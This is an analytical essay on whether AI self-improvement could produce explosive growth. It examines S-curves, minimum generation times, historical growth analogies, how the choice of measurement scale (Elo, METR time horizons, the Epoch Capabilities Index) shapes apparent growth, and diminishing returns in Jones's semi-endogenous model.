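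A large speed-up in growth counts as an explosion only if it starts from a trend that already matters and lasts long enough to make a large difference. If a bank raised its interest rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, savings would grow ten times faster but still slowly. A tenfold speed-up that lasted only a week would also have little effect.

### Straight lines

Felten argued that machine intelligence might grow in nearly a straight line. If machines' ability to design other machines is proportional only to the logarithm of their intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear. Felten concluded that there would be no explosion. But the equation describes only the shape of the curve, and its steepness depends on a constant that his argument leaves open.

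Suppose human researchers have been adding one unit of capability a year, and automated research adds ten. Starting from a capability of 1, growth is 1,000 per cent in the first year, 91 per cent in the second and 48 per cent in the third. The growth rate stays above 30 per cent through the fourth year, when capability reaches 41. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year would take about 126 years to grow 41-fold. By the tenth year the growth rate is about 11 per cent, and it keeps falling.

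If the threshold were Davidson's 30 per cent, this growth would stop being explosive after four years. Compared with the old trend, it is explosive throughout, because each year adds as much as ten years used to. Which standard is better depends on whether people care about the amount added or the proportion. Ten cures for diseases in the tenth year would be worth about as much as ten in the first, but ten more units of computing power would hardly be noticeable once there were a thousand.

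A feedback loop can produce linear growth of this kind. Ord points out that growth becomes linear if the generation time reaches a minimum and each generation adds a fixed amount. If human teams took twenty months to build each generation, and automated research took two months and added the same amount, growth would become ten times as fast. However, the feedback loop doesn't guarantee this speedup. If the machines only matched the human researchers' earlier pace, Felten would be right that no explosion had occurred.

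Ord calls the tenfold case a "linear speed-up", which is easily confused with linear growth. He means that progress along the old curve happens ten times as fast, whatever the curve's shape. A straight line would become a steeper straight line, and capability that used to double every two years would double about every ten weeks.

### S-curves

The equation for logistic growth is dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling and r sets the initial speed. When A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, though at first too slowly to notice.

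Suppose capability starts at 1, initially grows about tenfold a year, and has a ceiling of 1,000. The table compares this growth with a straight line that adds ten units a year.

| Year | Straight line | Growth during the year | S-curve | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 11 | 1,000% | 9.9 | 891% |
| 2 | 21 | 91% | 91 | 818% |
| 3 | 31 | 48% | 500 | 450% |
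| 4 | 41 | 32% | 909 | 82% |
| 5 | 51 | 24% | 990 | 9% |
| 10 | 101 | 11% | 1,000 | 0% |

The S-curve rises 500-fold to half its ceiling in about three years. At a constant 2 per cent a year, the same rise would take about 314 years. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 1.9 years, and after five years hardly any growth is left.

An S-curve can also be slow. If the same curve started growing at 2 per cent a year, it would take 222 years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling. Its graph would look the same except for the dates on the horizontal axis.

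The height of the ceiling has little effect on how long the growth takes. If the ceiling were a million instead of a thousand, the fast curve would reach the halfway point after six years instead of three, and the climb from 10 to 90 per cent would still take 1.9 years. But the ceiling determines how much capability grows in total. With a ceiling of only 2, capability would double and then stop growing, which would hardly count as an explosion however quickly it happened.

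Epidemics are a familiar case of growth that is both explosive and limited. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the total number of cases in an epidemic as a classic example of an S-curve. It rises exponentially until most people have caught the disease, then flattens because few are left to infect. If cases doubled every three days in a city of a million people, the disease could spread from one person to most of the city in about two months. Hospitals would still face a surge of patients, even though the disease was certain to run out of people to infect.

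A whole economy could grow in a similar burst. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the argument that AI might automate a large share of work in a brief period and lift output to a much higher level, after which growth could slow again. If automation raised world output tenfold in less than about nine years, growth would average more than 30 per cent a year, which meets Davidson's threshold. The same rise over twenty years would average only 12 per cent a year, too slow to meet the threshold.

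Growth can also be faster than exponential before it flattens. Ord suggests modelling this by subtracting a damping term that is negligible at first and later cancels the growth. This can turn a curve that would have reached infinity into an S-curve. For example, if capability A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = 0.1A², it initially grows at 10 per cent a year and reaches infinity after 10 years. With a ceiling of 1,000, the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/1000). Capability then passes 10 just after nine years and reaches half the ceiling about two and a half weeks after the original curve would have reached infinity. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes seven weeks. A logistic curve with the same ceiling and initial growth rate would take 44 years to make that climb.

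The steepest part of an S-curve can last decades or weeks, depending on how strongly each improvement feeds back into the next. So even if we knew that AI progress will follow an S-curve, and knew its ceiling and present speed, we couldn't tell whether growth will be explosive.

### A shortest generation and a ceiling

We can treat Solomonoff's series of doublings, in which each takes half as long as the one before, the same way. Suppose the first doubling still takes two years, but no doubling can take less than a month and capability can grow at most about a million-fold, which is twenty doublings.

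The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5 months. If the times kept halving, the next doubling would take three weeks, but here it and the fourteen after it take a month each. Capability therefore reaches its ceiling a little over five years after the start. At a constant pace of one doubling every two years, it would have taken forty years.

The original series reaches infinity after 48 months. In the limited version, capability at 48 months is less than a hundred times its starting level, but just over thirteen months later it is a million times the starting level. Even with limits, the process is too fast for most institutions to keep up with.

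This conclusion depends on how short the doublings can become, as the next table shows. The ceiling is the same in every row.

| Shortest possible doubling | Final speed compared with the starting pace | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 times | 5.1 years |
| 3 months | 8 times | 7.75 years |
| 6 months | 4 times | 12 years |
| 12 months | 2 times | 21 years |
| 24 months | No speed-up | 40 years |

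Growth becomes ten times as fast as it was at the start only if capability can double in less than about ten weeks. If the shortest possible doubling time were six months, capability would still grow a startling millionfold in twelve years, but growth would not become ten times as fast. Here the shortest possible doubling time determines whether growth is explosive, and how long it stays explosive depends on the ceiling.

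### Ord's phases

Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to have both a minimum generation time and a ceiling. Some feedback loops in AI development can take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffolding, the software that organises its work. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord thinks they would soon stop producing gains if the slower ones made no progress.

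If each generation improves capability by a constant proportion, he finds it quite plausible that growth would go through four phases. At first, human researchers do all the work, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the research, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once AI does all the research and generations cannot get any shorter, capability grows exponentially again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth flattens out as capability nears its ceiling.

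The limited version of Solomonoff's series follows this course from the second phase onwards. Capability grows 32-fold during the 46.5 months of the super-exponential phase, then nearly 33,000-fold during the 15 months of the machine-speed phase. Because the growth rate is constant in the later phase, someone watching for acceleration might conclude that the explosion was over before most of the growth had happened.

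An economic model by Robin Hanson has a similar pattern. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machine intelligence is widespread, and afterwards by roughly 40 per cent, the rate at which computing capacity was improving. Growth is exponential in both periods, so output never becomes infinite, but the growth rate rises about tenfold.

Ord's sequence is a possibility, not a forecast, and it depends on the limits taking effect in a particular order. If the ceiling in the example were only 32 times the starting level, capability would reach it just as generations stopped getting shorter, so there would be no machine-speed phase. If ideas became harder to find in each generation, capability would not grow by a constant proportion, so the machine-speed phase would not be exponential.

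### Population

World population once followed a curve that was heading for infinity, but its growth was never explosive. Von Foerster and his students fitted an equation in which the annual growth rate was about 1 divided by the number of years left until November 2026, when the equation predicted an infinite population. In 1960, with 66 years to go, the rate was about 1.5 per cent. It would not have reached 30 per cent until 2023, when the equation predicted about 55 billion people.

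Instead, the population had reached only about 8.3 billion by October 2026, less than three times its 1960 level. As the biologist Joel Cohen told DeGeurin, von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Von Foerster and his students had urged people to halve the birth rate, as SciTechDaily recounts, and roughly that happened, though not through the central planning they had in mind. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026). The whole curve would then look like a lopsided S with a slight fall at the end.

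This history also shows why the tenfold threshold should be measured against a recent trend. By von Foerster's equation, the population was growing ten times as fast in 1960 as in about 1360. That acceleration matters historically, but it was spread over six centuries, so nobody living through it would have noticed a sudden change.

The comparison between human population growth and AI is weakest on speed. People take decades to grow up and have children, and no amount of cooperation could have shortened that to a month. A company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it. Population history is therefore a poor guide to how fast a population of machines could grow.

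### The Industrial Revolution

Economic growth since the Industrial Revolution looks like the first three of Ord's phases on a much longer time scale: a slow trend, an acceleration, and then a faster trend that has held steady. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) notes that world economic growth accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, while output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. He argues that the loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children.

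Steady growth of 3 per cent a year is not explosive, but over 120 years it multiplies the economy about 35 times. Christiano counts a takeoff as fast if world output doubles without first doubling over a period up to four times as long. By this test, even the Industrial Revolution was slow. AI Impacts looked for fast takeoffs in the past and found only two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and there was probably another case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. If AI caused a fast takeoff, it would be the first in about 5,000 years.

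This record is limited as evidence, partly because the early figures are rough estimates. AI Impacts describes those from before 4000 BC as fairly sparse. The economist Jones also pointed to differing views of the historical growth pattern in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report. If growth accelerated smoothly for thousands of years, acceleration is normal and the last 150 years are the exception. If growth jumped from almost nothing to its modern rate, history contains only one or two such jumps, too few to show how often they happen or how large they can be.

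The Industrial Revolution shows that growth can become about ten times faster and stay that way without accelerating towards infinity. The change took generations, so it does not show that growth can speed up this much within a few years. It also does not show where the ceiling is, since the world economy has not reached one.

### Airspeed records

Aircraft speeds did reach a ceiling. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official airspeed record in 1906, at about 41 kilometres an hour, and in 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 reached about 3,530, a jet record that still stands. Alexander attributes the rise to three or four successive technologies, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better one, so the overall record is a series of stacked S-curves.

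Airspeed records rose 85-fold in seventy years, or about 6.6 per cent a year. This was faster than growth in most of the economy but below the 30 per cent threshold, and there was no earlier trend in powered flight to compare it with. Faster aeroplanes did not design their own successors, so their history provides little evidence about feedback loops.

The airspeed record is more useful as a warning that a plateau may not be a fundamental limit. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at about 7,270 kilometres an hour in 1967, so the record of 3,530 was not the limit of flight. In Alexander's account, the record stopped rising because the existing engines had reached their limit and there was too little economic or regulatory will to develop better ones. A plateau in AI could likewise mean that one method was exhausted, or that nobody wanted to pay for the next one.

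Every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but we can't infer from this when the curve will bend. Alexander gives the example of official solar power forecasts, which predicted year after year that installations were about to level off, while solar power kept growing at the same rate. Unless we can explain what will cause the bend, we have no particular reason to expect it soon.

### AlphaZero

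The closest precedent for fast, limited growth in AI itself is AlphaZero, a program introduced in 2017 by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random moves, and learned by playing against itself. As it improved, so did its opponent and the games it learned from. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs in the world. It gained comparatively little in the second half of its training, which lasted about nine hours in total.

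AlphaZero went from random play to beyond the best human players in four hours, which is explosive by any of these standards. Explaining that rise doesn't require infinite growth. AlphaZero's improvement then leveled off, but it was still better than any human player.

But this happens unusually easily in chess. A computer can play a whole game in seconds, and the rules determine who has won, so AlphaZero could repeat its feedback loop millions of times in a day. An AI system doing research has to train models and run experiments to test an idea, and some of those experiments take weeks. AlphaZero also improved only its play. Its learning method, which DeepMind's researchers had designed after years of work on earlier programs, stayed the same throughout training. We also can't tell from the curve alone whether it flattened because AlphaZero was approaching the limits of chess or only the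 limits of a neural network of that size.

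## Does the shape of the curve depend on how intelligence is measured?

DeepMind plotted AlphaZero's progress in Elo, the rating system that chess players use. If it had plotted the odds of AlphaZero beating a fixed opponent instead, the same games would have produced a curve of a different shape. Every measure of AI capability has this problem, because "linear", "exponential" and "S-shaped" describe how a number changes over time, and that number depends on the chosen scale as well as on the machine.

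### No agreed unit

People disagree about what intelligence is. Most tests of AI measure how much a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On his view, if two systems reach the same level, the one that needed less data and computing power is more intelligent. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on a definition and ranked all AI systems in the same order, they would still have to choose which numbers to attach to the ranking, and those numbers determine the shape of the growth curve.

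"Linear growth" makes sense only on a scale with equal intervals, and a percentage growth rate also requires a true zero. The Celsius scale, for example, has equal intervals, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120. But its zero is arbitrary, so 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1 degree. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, which makes ratios meaningful too.

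Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI's general capability meets even the requirement of equal intervals. A pupil who answers six out of ten maths questions correctly is probably better at maths than one who answers four, but not 50 per cent better. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, wants AI researchers to adopt the formal theory of measurement, which most of them currently work without. The theory sets out when numbers can represent a relation such as "at least as capable as".

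### One chess record, three curves

Chess has better scales than most fields, but the shape of the curve still depends on which one is used. The Bradley-Terry statistical model gives each player a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, rescaled to give convenient numbers. If draws are ignored, a player who is d points ahead has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning. A lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64 per cent chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

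Suppose a chess program starts 400 points behind a fixed opponent and gains 100 points every year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |
| 2 | −200 | 0.32 to 1 | 24% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 12 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 16 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line. The odds of winning grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and the probability of winning follows a logistic curve with a ceiling at 100 per cent. All three columns describe the same program playing the same games. Ord complains that papers report chess AI as improving only linearly, when they could equally well report it as improving exponentially.

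We might prefer the odds because they have a true zero and meaningful ratios, but they measure success against opponents, which is not quite the same as skill. Lewis notes that the best chess programs would never lose to a human, even over millions of games. He doubts that this makes them millions of times better at chess, since much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

### Scores that stop at 100 per cent

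Researchers usually test AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report the percentage a system completes. A system that already scores 95 per cent can gain only five more points, however much it improves, so the curve has to flatten near the top. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. A flattening score may mean AI progress is slowing, or only that the test has become too easy.

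Measuring how many tasks a system attempts per failure, instead of its success rate, removes the ceiling of 100 per cent. Suppose a system's error rate falls tenfold every year, so that its success rate goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent. The success rate rises by nine points in the first year and by less than one in the next, which looks like stagnation. Engineers might say that the system gains one "nine" of reliability a year, which is linear growth. The average number of tasks it attempts per failure goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, which is exponential growth.

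Which of these numbers matters depends on what the system is for. Lewis contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs. Nearly all of the autopilot's value may come from eliminating the last fraction of a per cent of errors, while the scientific system could be transformative even with a low success rate.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of measure can determine a policy conclusion. It compares a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the first improves faster. On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between their systems eventually shrinks to nothing. If the measure is nines of reliability, the gap keeps growing. A regulator looking at percentages might therefore expect the most advanced capabilities to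 spread to everyone, while one counting nines might expect them to stay with a few rich companies.

### The time horizon and the capabilities index

Two measures without a ceiling now dominate discussion of AI progress. One is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to each system's results, with the predicted chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success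 is 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way and is shorter.

A two-hour horizon means that METR expects the system to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. It does not measure how long the system can work alone, and AI typically completes such tasks several times faster than an expert. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

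The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each AI model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, choosing the values for which 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))) best fits the observed scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The index has no maximum, because harder benchmarks can measure progress after easier ones saturate. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

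Because benchmarks differ in slope, the same improvement in a model can raise its score much more on one than on another. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A steady gain of 15 points a year would multiply the horizon by eight every year. Ho and colleagues found the same exponential relationship on the index's original scale, where the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C) and C is a model's score. They measured a steady gain of 0.55 units a year among the most capable models, which multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year. Progress looks steady and incremental on a graph of the index but like a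 runaway on a graph of the horizon, though Lewis calls the two graphs "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

### Which scale is closer to the truth?

Hours seem a more natural unit than index points, but each added hour may not represent the same gain in ability. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a greater advance than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but he finds similarly odd results lower on the scale.

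Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may reflect how long people take on the tasks as much as how AI improves. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code, but few people would call them ten times more intelligent. If each equal step in difficulty doubles the time people need, AI's time horizon grows exponentially even when its ability improves at a steady rate.

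The index does not settle whether progress is linear or exponential, because its equal intervals come from an assumption. Epoch AI considers a ten-point gain equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but Lewis objects that this depends on the logistic formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula made of straight lines, which fitted the scores about equally well. Lewis concedes that we may perceive ability logarithmically, as we do loudness, in which case exponential growth in the time horizon would be the truer description. For general capability, his scepticism seems right. Neither the index nor the time horizon can establish which kind of growth is "really" happening, though both are useful for ranking systems and noticing a change of pace.

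The scale can affect which curve appears to fit the data. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing a short horizon by half counts as much as missing a long one by half. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizon in minutes. On that scale, a ten-minute error counts the same whether the true horizon is one minute or two hours, so the most recent models largely determine the result. Their curve stopped steepening on 6 June 2025, while METR saw no sign of a slowdown. Ge and colleagues did not rule out continued exponential growth and mainly wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. However, their S-curve implied that the horizon would gain fewer minutes each month after June 2025, and Opus 4.6 then added about seven hours.

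### When infinity means 100 per cent

A change of scale can also create an infinity. Suppose an AI system completes 90 per cent of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a month. After m months it fails at (10 − m) per cent of them, so the average number of tasks per failure is 100/(10 − m). This number is 10 at the start, 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and it grows without limit as the tenth month ends. The formula describes singular growth with an exponent of 2, even though the success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent.

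Ord makes this point with mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering, and borrows a distinction from physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, meaning that it came from his choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre of the black hole is an essential singularity, which remains in any coordinates. A machine that never fails at a certain kind of task has an infinite mean time between failures but a finite success rate of 100 per cent, so its infinity is like a coordinate singularity in that it comes from the choice of measure.

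METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. In its formula, the chance of success at a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β determines how sharply success falls with length. As h goes to infinity, the chance of success approaches 100 per cent for every task length, so a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests. Ord notes that it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. He also doubts that an infinite horizon would drive an explosion, because a longer horizon does not by itself make the next generation of AI arrive sooner.

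Something close to this has already happened with a variant of the measure. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which AI and human success rates cross. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because it roughly matched METR's human testers and the two success-rate curves barely crossed. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. METR (2026) describes a similar measure, the largest budget at which an AI system does at least as well as a person with the same budget. This measure has no finite value once AI does better at every budget.

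### What survives a change of scale

Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without bound, so does the other. Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths are similar, as are a time horizon and its logarithm. If growth is singular on one measure, meaning that it passes every finite level before a certain date, it is also singular on any similar measure. For example, if a time horizon grows this way, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm of a number rises without limit as the number does. A success rate and a mean time between failures are not similar, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so growth can be singular in mean time between failures but not in success rate.

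Growth can be super-exponential on one measure but not on a similar one. Ord's earlier example, capability that grows as e^(0.05t²), is super-exponential, but its logarithm, 0.05t², grows only quadratically. The claim that AI progress has become faster than exponential therefore means little without a stated measure.

Generation times do not depend on the capability scale, because people measure them in days or months. So the rule that a minimum generation time prevents singular growth holds on any measure that gives every system a finite score. This is another reason to pay attention to generation times, which are much easier to define than intelligence.

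### "Only linear"

The claim that AI progress is "only linear" has the same weakness. On the Epoch index, linear progress means exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do. Felten's argument that machine intelligence would grow almost linearly, as T log T, also depends on his unit. On a scale that rises tenfold whenever Felten's score rises by one, the same machines' scores would grow faster than exponentially, although scores on both scales would always remain finite. To conclude that there will be no explosion, Felten would have to explain why equal steps on his scale are equally important.

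An exponential curve on the time horizon does not prove that an explosion is under way either. If the horizon grows from one hour to eight in the first year and to 64 in the second, it gains seven hours and then 56, but the index rises by the same amount in both years.

The threshold for explosive growth, ten years of progress in one, avoids much of this trouble because it compares lengths of time. Suppose the index has been rising by 15 points a year and the time horizon has been growing eightfold a year. If ten years of progress then happen in one, the index rises by 150 points and the time horizon grows about a billionfold. Both meet the threshold. Analysts could still disagree about how the old trend would have continued, but they would not have to agree on a unit of intelligence.

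## Do diminishing returns stop the feedback loop?

When AI systems do AI research, improving them increases the research effort, but each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the added effort outweighs the added difficulty. Philosophers have mostly used examples to argue about this balance, while economists have modeled it with equations and tried to measure it.

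### Chalmers's premise

Chalmers based his case for an intelligence explosion on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that when designers become more intelligent, their ability to design intelligent machines rises in the same proportion. If designers build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, and each machine then does the same, intelligence grows about elevenfold in 25 generations. Chalmers thought the steps were more likely to get bigger than smaller, because a 10 per cent gain in ability could lead to all sorts of breakthroughs. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important, although Chalmers considered the difference in their abilities relatively small.

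The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it gives no reason to expect equally large gains after many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers moves from intelligence to design ability without justifying the step. In Thorstad's view, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout does not fix the argument, because it is doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing's achievements suggest that his design ability was far above average.

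These objections defeat the example, and the thesis is also ambiguous. If "ability to design" means the amount of useful research a system can do in a year, progress could slow down even if the thesis is true, because each successor might take more research than the last. If it means the size of the improvement that the research achieves, Chalmers has assumed the point in dispute, that extra ability always makes up for extra difficulty.

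### Thorstad's fishing pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The fish near the surface take minutes to catch, but later ones take hours, days or weeks. Many fields seem to follow this pattern. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty US-approved drugs, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

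Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it. He allows one partial exception, since human researchers slow down partly because they have to master a growing body of knowledge, and AI systems are very good at that.

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that accelerating growth will continue until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that takes AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is concerned with long sequences of improvements, in which even a small loss at each step adds up to a large one.

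Diminishing returns can still leave room for large growth. Suppose the first cycle of self-improvement doubles capability, a gain of 100 per cent, and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, so the next two are 90 and 81 per cent. After ten cycles, capability is about 140 times its starting level, compared with 1,024 times if every cycle had doubled it. As the gains shrink towards zero, capability levels off at about 3,500 times its starting level. Thorstad is right that the losses compound, but two writers he cites set their minimum target for an intelligence explosion at only 100 to 1,000 times the human level. If each gain were instead half the size of the one before, capability would grow less than fivefold.

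Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against acceleration that continues through many orders of magnitude than against a rapid rise that later levels off. How far such a rise would go depends on how quickly research gets harder and how quickly AI adds research effort. We need a model to compare those two rates.

### The semi-endogenous growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it is dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the general pace.

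The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1/2, a team has to be four times as large to work twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, the same researchers add a constant amount every year, so the percentage rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort, which means that β is above 0.

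Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so steady growth requires a steadily growing research workforce. Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research inside the economy but cannot continue without growth in something outside the model, usually population.

The return to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. For example, if λ is 1/2 and β is 1/4, then r is 2, and efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles.

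Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. Doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β), which is the power law dA/dt = kA^p with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. A doubling of efficiency then doubles the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces more than one further doubling of efficiency.

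Some papers use the letter r for the exponent p. This is easy to miss because the exponent and the return to research both have a threshold of 1, but they otherwise differ. If λ is 1/2 and the return to research is 2, the exponent is only 1.25. Growth that starts at 10 per cent a year reaches infinity in 40 years with an exponent of 1.25, and in 10 years with an exponent of 2.

Thorstad's evidence establishes that β is above 0, but to rule out acceleration in this model, he would have to show that β is greater than λ. He acknowledges that several defenders of explosive growth already include diminishing returns in their models.

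### Moore's law as a test case

Thorstad's example of computer chips illustrates this distinction. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers had to increase their research effort about eighteenfold to sustain Moore's law. Economists cite this as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find. But chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times in that period, or once every two years, while research effort doubled only about 4.2 times. The return to research was therefore about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort. If chips had been able to do chip research in proportion to their capacity, progress would have accelerated despite the diminishing returns.

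Thorstad uses the eighteenfold figure against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a model in which intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. Bostrom supposed that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. In the semi-endogenous model, this means β is 0 and, if λ is 1, the exponent p is 2. Thorstad is right that the effort behind better chips was far from constant, but correcting for this lowers p only to about 1.8, and intelligence in the model still approaches infinity.

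Thorstad's case against Bostrom must therefore rest on another of his claims, that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale, since a linear rise in a chess rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

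The feedback loop needs only an increase in useful research, which is easier to define than an increase in intelligence. Suppose research labour grows in proportion to A^s instead of A, with s below 1. Progress then accelerates only if s × r is above 1. For that to happen, doubling chip capacity would have to raise the amount of research that AI can do by only about 15 per cent if r is 5, but by 78 per cent if r is 1.2. Thorstad's objection is much more serious when r is 1.2, and estimates for AI software are closer to 1.2 than to 5.

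### Estimates of the return to research

During steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects several estimates of this ratio, which Epoch AI made from the history of different kinds of software.

| Type of software | Estimated r |
|---|---|
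| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Training systems to recognise images | 1.4 |
| General problem solvers | 3.5 |

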